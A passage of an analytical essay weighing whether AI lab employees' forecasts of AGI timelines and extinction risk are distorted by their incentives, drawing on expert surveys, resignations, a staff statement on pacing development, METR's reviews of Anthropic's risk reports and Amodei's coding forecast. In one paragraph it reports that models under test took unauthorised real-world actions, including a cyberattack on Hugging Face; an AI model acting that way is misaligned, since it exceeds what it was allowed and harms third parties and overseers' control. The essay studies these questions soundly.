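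LEAP's 2050 date for AGI is close to ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI, but the two questions differ. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as human labour. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and must cost less than human labour, but it only has to be feasible, not commercially available.

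Most of these differences make LEAP's milestone easier to reach. Requiring a commercial product makes it harder, and so does the rule that more than half of LEAP's panellists must agree that AGI exists.

LEAP's median date of 2050 also assumes that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, there is a 75% chance that the panel will agree by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. Ignoring the condition therefore makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it is, although this estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different answers.

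Even without that adjustment, experts surveyed in 2026 gave a later date than researchers did in 2023, although the 2026 milestone was mostly easier. LEAP surveyed different people, more than half of them economists and policy specialists, so the later date does not mean that opinion has shifted. The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches ESPAI's only by coincidence.

### Risk estimates and the XPT

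Experts and forecasters differ most on the risk of extinction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the AI experts' median estimate was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither group changed its estimate much after months of debate.

If the experts had known facts that the superforecasters lacked, debate should have brought their forecasts closer. The gap more likely came from things that are hard to convey in an argument, such as a feel for the technology or a view of how useful past catastrophes are for estimating the risk of a new one. Bias could also survive a debate, as it did among the student debaters. We can't tell from the XPT whether pay contributed, because its experts and superforecasters differed in training and forecasting habits as well as careers.

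LEAP asked about a less extreme catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how quickly AI advances by 2030.

| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' 2% and 10% estimates each assume one of these scenarios, so neither is their overall estimate of the risk.

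Two people can agree about how dangerous AI would be at each speed of progress and still give different risk estimates. Suppose an academic and a lab researcher both accept LEAP's figures for 2100. Leaving out the middle scenario for simplicity, these put the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The academic gives rapid progress a 20% chance, so their overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The lab researcher gives it a 70% chance, so theirs is 7.6%. All of the difference comes from their expectations about speed. If an employer's influence made the lab researcher's timeline too early, it would also have made the risk estimate too high, even if the company would rather its staff sounded reassuring.

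In the institute's survey, the median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30%.

Academics and industry researchers in ESPAI both gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5%, but their views could still differ moderately. About 20% of all respondents gave a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%. If nearly all of them answered exactly 5%, then 45% of industry researchers and 38% of academics could have answered 10% or more without moving either median from 5%. The shared median is still evidence against a dramatic difference in either direction.

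### Differences over policy and trust

Employers' interests are often more obvious in policy questions than in questions about when AI will reach a milestone. An AI company that needs text to train its models benefits directly from rules that let it use anything public, but it benefits less directly from a prediction that a milestone will arrive in 2035 rather than 2045. If pay affects researchers' opinions, it might therefore affect their views on policy more than their forecasts.

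O'Donovan and colleagues tested something close to this in their 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers, 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations. The table gives their comparisons of industry and academic researchers.

| View | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should train AI only on text and images whose creators have given explicit permission | 47% | 43% |
| Hype is the biggest worry | 4% | 7% |
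| Jobs are the biggest worry | 7% | 9% |
| Environmental harm is the biggest worry | 2% | 0% |
| Existential risk is the biggest worry | 3% | 3% |

The 4-point difference over training data was not statistically significant. The survey included fewer than 1,000 people from outside universities and research organisations, so chance alone could produce a gap of about that size. If attitudes follow a bell curve, 4 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap between academic and industry toxicologists over animal tests was about a quarter of a standard deviation in Britain and three quarters in the United States.

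In the same survey, industry researchers, academics and the British public largely agreed on whether companies should need permission to train AI on public data, the question where AI companies' interests are clearest. Leaving out "don't know" answers, about 49% of the public, 49% of academics and 45% of industry researchers wanted explicit permission to be required. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), an earlier account of the survey, gave a different impression. It reported that 25% of industry researchers would let companies train on any public data, compared with 20% of the public, and that academics sided with the public. Those figures include "don't know" answers, which were much more common among the public (25%) than among researchers (5%).

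Researchers in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Working for a company may lead them to play down danger, or they may be used to products that usually work as intended. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, which fits poorly with the idea that companies turn their staff into enthusiasts. O'Donovan and colleagues cite earlier sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step away.

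Researchers' worry about hype varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with where they worked. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable and 2% of those who did. That 8-point gap is more than twice the 3-point gap between industry and academia.

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed American adults and 1,013 AI experts. eWeek reports that 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The 4-point gap is barely more than sampling error. If working in AI generally made people loyal to the industry, the experts should have trusted it far more than the public did.

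An average across all experts could hide a large difference by employer. If half the experts worked at universities and 70% of them distrusted the companies, while 40% of the other half did, the combined figure would also be 55%. Pew's experts did differ by gender, with 63% of men but only 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States. That gap is far larger than the one between experts and the public on trust.

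Researchers and the public differ much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, saw no way for AI to have a positive effect on people's lives. Yet both groups' top three choices from a list of harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. People who choose to work on AI are likely to see more good in it, so self-selection could explain this pattern without any influence from employers.

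These results do not show that employers affect opinions about policy and trust more than they affect forecasts of dates. The gap on training data is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and LEAP could not reliably detect even one several times larger in a forecast of dates, so both effects could be equally small. Also, most industry researchers in these surveys work outside frontier labs, many for companies that gain nothing from looser rules on training data.

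### Support for slowing down

Lab staff might be expected to differ most from everyone else on whether to slow AI development, because slower progress could cost their employers money. In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which suggests that this view is now common in the field.

We can learn little about lab staff's views from the overall figure, because so small a group can barely change it. Suppose that 52% of respondents favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and that one in twenty worked at a frontier lab. Support among everyone else would be about 55% if none of the lab staff agreed, and about 49% if all of them did.

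Other surveys find different levels of support, but they also ask different questions. Tech Brew reports that in O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Someone who disagrees with that may be content with the present pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll of the American public, but people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop it. Researchers' opinions may well be approaching the public's, but these figures can't establish that.

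In the 2024 survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Because people with that belief are more likely to join a frontier lab, one might expect lab staff to oppose slowing down even if their salaries had no effect on their opinions.

In July 2026, 1,386 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, which is a weaker request than asking companies to slow down now. The signatories would be 14% of eligible employees if the companies had 10,000 in total, and about 5% if they had 30,000. The number of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed, or how many agreed but preferred not to sign.

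The signatories may not deserve extra credit for speaking against their own financial interests. According to the statement, each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. An agreement that bound every company could relieve that pressure, and might cost each of them much less than slowing down alone.

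## Whether lab staff overstate or understate timelines and risk

Surveys include too few lab staff to show whether they tend to overstate or understate timelines and risk. Readers can still consider what staff would gain from exaggerating or understating each kind of claim. In a few cases, they can also compare a lab's public statements with its staff's private ones or with its internal data.

### What a lab gains from each claim

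A lab employee who sounds alarmed or excited about AI could be claiming that powerful AI will arrive soon, that AI in general is dangerous, that their employer's own models are unsafe, or that the next product will be impressive, and the incentives differ for each claim.

| Claim | Who gains from exaggerating it | Who gains from understating it |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive soon | Companies raising money or hiring, and anyone who wants governments to act quickly | Companies that want to avoid new rules or hide progress from rivals |
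| AI in general is dangerous | Companies that want to seem powerful or responsible, and safety teams that want more staff | Companies that fear regulation, lawsuits or public anger, and staff who want to feel comfortable about their work |
| The company's own models are unsafe | Rivals, and safety teams asking for more resources | The company, when it deals with customers, regulators, courts and investors |
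| The next product will be impressive | Executives, sales staff and shareholders | Companies hiding their plans from rivals |

The incentives are clearest when an AI lab makes claims about its own models, because it is in much the same position as a chemical company asked about its chemicals. They are also fairly clear for claims about its next product, but customers can check those within months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI told journalists in September it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. That announcement could help a company preparing to sell shares, but it would damage the company's credibility if the model disappointed.

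Selling shares to the public gives AI companies incentives both to understate and to overstate risk. Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Investors would pay that only if they expected enormous growth, and fears of a disaster or strict regulation could put them off. But US companies must disclose risks in the prospectus they publish before listing. Shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk, while adding one more to a long list carries little downside. A warning about extinction in a prospectus would therefore be weak evidence of what executives believe.

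AI companies also disagree about which policies suit them. Axios reports that the political group Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the investment firm a16z and others. It is one of several industry-backed groups that favour innovation and oppose a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic, which supports more regulation, backed a rival group, Public First Action. Talk of danger helps Anthropic's campaign and hurts the other, so adjusting every lab's forecasts in the same way for its policy interests would be wrong for at least one company.

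Executives may also have personal reasons to sound reassuring. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Authorities found a manifesto in which the man warned that AI would cause human extinction.

### Executives, shareholders, safety staff and people who leave

Executives have the strongest financial reason to misreport their beliefs, because their words can affect their company's value. Suppose an optimistic interview raises the company's value by 0.01%. A founder with $10 billion in shares gains $1 million, while an engineer with $2 million in shares gains $200. The engineer therefore has almost no financial reason to mislead anyone, though motivated reasoning is still possible.

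Anthropic seems to worry about its employees' motives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company asks job candidates about putting its mission ahead of its future share price, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons. One employee with shares has written publicly that owning them doesn't much affect his or her decisions. The same employee had considered committing all of the shares to charity, mainly so that at least one person at the company would be visibly free of this bias. The forensic experts were sure that their side had not influenced them, which is a reason not to rely on the employee's self-assessment. Giving the shares away, however, would remove one source of bias whether or not the owner could detect it.

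Safety staff's careers depend on AI being dangerous, which could make their risk estimates too high. But they are also responsible for making their employer's models safe, so they may be reluctant to admit that their methods are failing. Some also show their employer what they plan to publish. Joe Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic to help shape its model's character when he wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which discusses safety-minded people working at labs. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself.

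Former staff can speak more freely, but they may still own shares or work for a competitor. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic, a competitor, which gives him a reason to keep making that criticism but doesn't make it wrong. People who resign on principle may also want to believe that the danger justified what they gave up.

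The obvious way for staff who stay at a lab to ease their consciences is to decide that the risk is small. They can also accept that the risk is large but believe that someone else would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who reasoned this way. If he is right, wishful thinking at the labs may distort risk estimates less than it distorts beliefs about how much good the lab does by taking part. It could also make timeline estimates too early, because staff who think powerful AI is imminent whatever they do will feel less responsible for it.

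### The argument that early timelines are hype

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that several pressures push people towards claiming that human-level AI is near. Predicting an early date attracts money and attention, while researchers who publicly criticise the hype face hostility from colleagues. People who expect AI soon can also say that their reasons are too dangerous to publish, which stops outsiders from checking them. As a sign that these pressures matter, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected an AI "singularity" within ten years.

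The writer Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines. But he pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at non-profits, and that many of the people Taylor criticised were professors. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. He compared Taylor's criticism to calling a political party a scam because its supporters are biased, without asking whether the other party's supporters are biased too. Another participant added that universities and think tanks have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice about it.

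Taylor replied that she had chosen to cover one set of distortions and that others could be modelled alongside it. That is a fair defence, but it means readers can't use her argument to work out how far to adjust a forecast date. Researchers who remember earlier collapses in AI funding have a reason to sound cautious, and another reader of the essay thought late dates were then the respectable view in the field. In late 2018 even Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and had as much to gain from hype as anyone, said publicly that human-level AI was nowhere close.

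Alexander also objected to calling honest people's biased reasoning a "scam", a word he wanted to keep for deliberate deception. Anonymous surveys of lab staff would help correct forecasts for deliberate deception but not for honest bias.

### Reading warnings as marketing

A newer version of the hype argument is that when a company warns its technology could end the world, it also implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which investors may find attractive. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported in June that critics saw the two companies' warnings as fear-mongering or a calculated attempt to win over investors before the companies sold shares. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the September warnings came just before the expected listings. Axios reports that Altman has accused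 Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he runs its main competitor.

The timing of the warnings, ahead of a share sale, is weaker evidence of overstatement than it looks. A coming sale might lead a company to repeat a warning more loudly, but its founders already believed the warning a decade earlier. Benthall acknowledges that these worries are old and helped motivate many of the labs' founders. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, published AI researchers already gave a median 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. There was also another reason for alarm in 2026. Nolan reports that models being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

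Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have said that AI could cause human extinction, but most executives at larger technology companies have played the idea down or dismissed it. If talk of extinction reliably raised a company's value, those larger companies should have used it too. The comparison is imperfect because an established company sells mainly to cautious customers today, while a young lab's value depends more on what its technology might become.

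The marketing theory predicts that a company using fear to sell its products will say that AI in general is dangerous but that its own is in safe hands. Anthropic's official response to Coxon's resignation partly fits, since it referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), departed from this pattern. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His risk estimate could serve as marketing, but it is hard to see how saying that the company has no plan would help sell anything.

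### Rules that kept staff quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and the company released most former staff from them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat still gave people a financial reason not to criticise the company.

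In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of AI's risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using such agreements to block criticism about risk, let employees report concerns anonymously, and not retaliate against people who spoke publicly after other channels had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

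Rules like these would have made public statements by lab staff more reassuring than their private beliefs. They matter mainly for statements made before mid-2024. They would have had little effect on an anonymous survey such as ESPAI, and none on people who had never thought of criticising the company.

### Coxon's resignation and what his colleagues said

Coxon had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years before he wrote that executives soften their language in public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon said both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

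Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (*Scoop*, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would. That admission makes him more credible, but it also means that he was forecasting what the company would do rather than reporting misconduct he had witnessed.

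Colleagues supported the general claim. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to paddo, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

If Marks is right that senior staff worry most, money alone can't determine what people at Anthropic believe, because senior staff usually have the most shares. Self-selection could explain the difference, since the founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, while later recruits joined a large and successful company. Senior staff may also know more. But Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues and had not surveyed them, and because he leads a safety team, he probably talks most with senior people who care about safety.

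The replies also complicate Coxon's claim about softened language. Some senior people evidently will state their fears publicly once a colleague has done so. Paddo, borrowing a term from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, calls this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief after discovering that others share it. Their silence before September may have hidden how worried lab staff were. The public record since then may overstate that worry, because employees who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to contradict a popular colleague.

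People outside the labs disagreed about the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Neither is a neutral check on lab staff, since Christiano has worked on AI safety for years and the Pentagon has its own reasons to want AI development to continue.

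### Anthropic's public and private reports

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* allows a more direct comparison, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was a factor just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

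The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In a document about whether its models were safe, Anthropic chose wording that made its progress sound slower, though a company trying to impress investors would have had good reason to round 1.97 up. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid appearing to cross a threshold or to keep information from competitors, or it may have believed the estimate was too high. Its choice is the opposite of what one would expect from the hype argument, but this is only one case and the difference was small.

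To measure the acceleration itself, METR staff also worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives their main estimate, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

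These figures don't directly contradict the August report, because they measure how quickly the models improved for any reason, while Anthropic had described how much AI sped up its research. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the simplest reading is that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is still below 2, but the uncertainty range includes 2.

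Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. If the labs had greatly exaggerated their current progress, an outside group with access to internal data should have found much less than they claimed. METR found no such gap at Anthropic. However, its study can't show whether Amodei's dates for human-level AI are right, because rapid progress on well-specified tasks might not carry over to messier work.

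Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and it matters to anyone using lab statements because secrecy can make a lab look slower than it is, even when the lab has no wish to mislead the public.

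METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free in the work. Anthropic could have blocked another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but they say that the company redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. METR's staff chose to work on AI risk, so they may be inclined to find acceleration important. But they also criticised evidence from Anthropic's employees. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

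### How much a warning should count

People often find a warning more convincing when the speaker has something to lose by giving it. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a warning indicates that the speaker believes it. The ratio is the share of people who would give the warning if they believed it, divided by the share who would give it if they did not. Multiplying the prior odds that the speaker believes the warning by this ratio gives the odds after hearing it.

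Suppose 30% of lab researchers who believe the risk is high would warn the public, and 5% of those who don't believe it would warn anyway, perhaps for attention. Researchers who believe the risk is high are then six times as likely to warn as those who don't. If a reader thought there was a 25% chance that a particular researcher believed the risk was high, the odds were 1 to 3. A warning from that researcher raises them to 6 to 3, or a probability of 67%.

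If warning also brings rewards such as investment, praise or a better job, more non-believers will give warnings. If 15% of them do, the ratio falls to 2, and the same warning raises the probability only to 40%. The table also includes a third case, where a gag agreement stops nine out of ten warnings from both groups.

| Situation | Believers who warn | Non-believers who warn | Chance of belief after a warning | Chance of belief after silence |
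|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning is costly | 30% | 5% | 67% | 20% |
| Warning also pays | 30% | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Warning is costly and staff are gagged | 3% | 0.5% | 67% | just under 25% |

A gag agreement, such as OpenAI's before 2024, makes employees' silence almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't weaken the warnings that some give anyway. If OpenAI's agreement mainly deterred people who were less certain, a warning from someone who spoke out was even stronger evidence that they believed it.

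These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often non-believers warn, but they still help in comparing statements. Coxon gave up shares, which most people wouldn't do for a warning they didn't believe, although his posts also brought him enormous attention. Hubinger kept his job, and his high estimate of AI risk in general fits his employer's public image, so it is closer to the case where warning benefits the speaker. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is closer to the case where warning hurts the speaker, even though he made both statements in the same exchange.

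The ratio of 6 applies to a person chosen in advance. Readers usually hear about whoever spoke out, and a large company will often have someone who does. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, and each year 1 in 1,000 believers and 1 in 6,000 non-believers resign with a public warning. The probability of at least one such resignation in a year would be about 83% if half the staff were believers and 53% if a tenth were. Learning that someone has resigned with a warning therefore multiplies the odds that half the staff are believers, as opposed to a tenth, by only about 1.6 rather than 6.

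A sincere warning can also be mistaken. Suppose that half of lab researchers would believe the risk was high if it were, and a quarter would believe so if it were not. If warning harms researchers, 17.5% of them would warn in the first case and 11.25% in the second, so a warning multiplies the odds that the risk is high by about 1.6. If warning benefits them, the multiplier falls to 1.2. A public sacrifice can therefore remove most doubts about researchers' sincerity while adding little to what we know about the risk.

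Ten colleagues who give the same warning provide less evidence than ten independent forecasters would, because they have read the same internal results and talked to each other. If one has misjudged the risk, the others probably have too.

### The 2026 statement by lab employees

The largest public statement by lab staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 request for ways to slow the automation of AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the total later reached 1,386. Signing required a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic. An employee whose boss has already signed risks little by signing too, and may even gain from it, so a signature resembles the case in which a warning also benefits the person giving it.

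The signatories were also self-selected, and their comments show that their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google was far more tentative, arguing that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Someone could accept her argument while expecting human-level AI in 2060 and giving extinction a negligible chance.

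Two other signatories from Google wrote that the speed of recent progress had surprised them. If most lab staff were surprised in the same way, that would suggest they had underestimated how fast AI would advance. But colleagues who had expected faster progress had little reason to sign, so we can't tell from the comments which kind of surprise was more common.

A coordinated slowdown would relieve the competitive pressure on each company, and it could also preserve the leading companies' advantage and produce rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Signing the statement would then be partly self-interested, even if every signatory was sincere.

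That explanation fits some signatories better than others. John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much younger company that a slowdown could leave permanently behind. Investors who value Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion are paying for rapid growth, which a slowdown would threaten. And the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, which would take years to give them an advantage over competitors, if it ever did.

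The statement is better evidence about timelines than about the probability of extinction. Some of its signatories run the research that their companies think AI may soon automate, but the statement gives no probability of catastrophe, so a reader can't use it to decide whether the labs' risk estimates should be 5% or 25%.

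## What lab staff know and how past forecasts turned out

Lab staff see evidence that outsiders don't, so a reader who discounts their forecasts because of their incentives also needs to know how much that evidence improves their accuracy. Past forecasts help a little, because several predictions about AI by lab leaders, academics, superforecasters and interested members of the public can now be checked against what happened.

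### What staff see before the public does

In a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe. During that time, Anthropic's employees knew something about the state of AI that outside forecasters could only guess at.

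A later case shows how this affects a forecast. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. When LEAP asked its panel about time horizons on 20 April 2026, the best published figure at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Anthropic's researchers had been using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, since at least March. On 8 May, METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice the figure LEAP's panellists had started from.

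Staff also see results from models still in training, failed experiments, and how much the company relies on its own AI. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported in September that Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from nothing in February. Employees could watch the increase month by month. Some of what they see never becomes public, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

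Nobody has measured how far ahead this puts them. Judging by the two Claude models, the lead is about two to six months for a finished model, and people who see early results from the next one may be further ahead. But few employees see everything, and nobody at one lab sees another lab's unreleased work. Amodei also said in the interview that developers don't truly know what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

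### How quickly the advantage fades

A lead of a few months is worth much more for a forecast of next year than for a forecast of 2046. Suppose that each month brings a surprise about AI progress, good or bad, and that the surprises are independent of each other. The typical error of a forecast then grows with the square root of how far ahead it looks. If lab staff already know what outsiders will learn over the next *L* months, then for a forecast *T* months ahead

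staff error ÷ outsider error = √((*T* − *L*) / *T*)

| How far ahead the forecast looks | Staff error with a 3-month lead | Staff error with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% of an outsider's | 71% of an outsider's |
| 5 years | 97% | 95% |
| 20 years | 99% | 99% |

A six-month lead reduces the error in a one-year forecast by almost 30% and the error in a twenty-year forecast by about 1%. The formula probably understates the long-range advantage, because it treats surprises as independent and they aren't. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, for example, someone who notices early has learned something about the pace of progress for years to come. Lab staff may also understand better which methods will keep working, though this is harder to check, and they can more easily believe they have this knowledge when they don't.

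Private information helps even less with extinction risk. That risk depends on how systems much more capable than today's will behave, whether their developers will notice if something is wrong, and what governments and rival companies will do. Staff may be the first to see a model misbehave in a test, which is useful evidence, but they still have to guess what it implies about systems that nobody has built. An engineer who expects a model to pass a coding test also finds out within weeks whether that was right, while nobody has been able to check whether 5% is a good estimate of the chance of extinction.

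### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made the best-known short-range forecast by a lab leader in the same March 2025 interview. He said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) reported the first prediction as 90% of "all the code produced", and its photo caption dropped the "may" from the second.

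If Amodei meant all the world's code, he was wrong. Almost a year later, METR (2026) reported that about 4% of changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, came from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Other AI tools also wrote code, and people submit AI-written code under their own names, but these seem very unlikely to have raised the total close to 90%.

A more generous reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. The table shows what people reported about that code over the next eighteen months. Its sources are Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Fortune (2026), Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

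| Date | Months after the forecast | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 10 | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny, of Anthropic |
| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% of code contributions | Anthropic's share prospectus |

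The figures of nearly 100% in January and 80% in May differ mainly because people counted different code; the share can't really have fallen that much. Merged code is code that has joined the company's shared codebase. Some of the higher figures also include experiments and throwaway scripts. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and AI also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code, so an executive could honestly quote either number.

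In October 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added a moment later that it held "on many teams", though not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, judged that AI was writing 90% of merged code on only a minority of teams and that the prediction had failed. It noted that Amodei had an incentive both to seem right and to make progress look fast. It advised readers not to put much trust in his offhand remarks, but said it still believed precise claims in Anthropic's formal documents about its models.

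Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. That is three or four times the midpoint of Amodei's three-to-six-month range. This estimate assumes that the two figures count roughly the same thing, but Montoro notes that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", and Anthropic says its May figure is conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's work.

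Yet before Claude Code's launch in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. Amodei predicted an enormous change when it had barely begun, and his date was about a year too early. Moving that date back by a year would have made the forecast nearly right, so a modest correction would have served readers much better than dismissing it as hype. One forecast can't establish how large the correction should usually be, and Amodei probably knew more about coding at Anthropic than about almost anything else he has predicted.

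### Other dated claims by lab leaders

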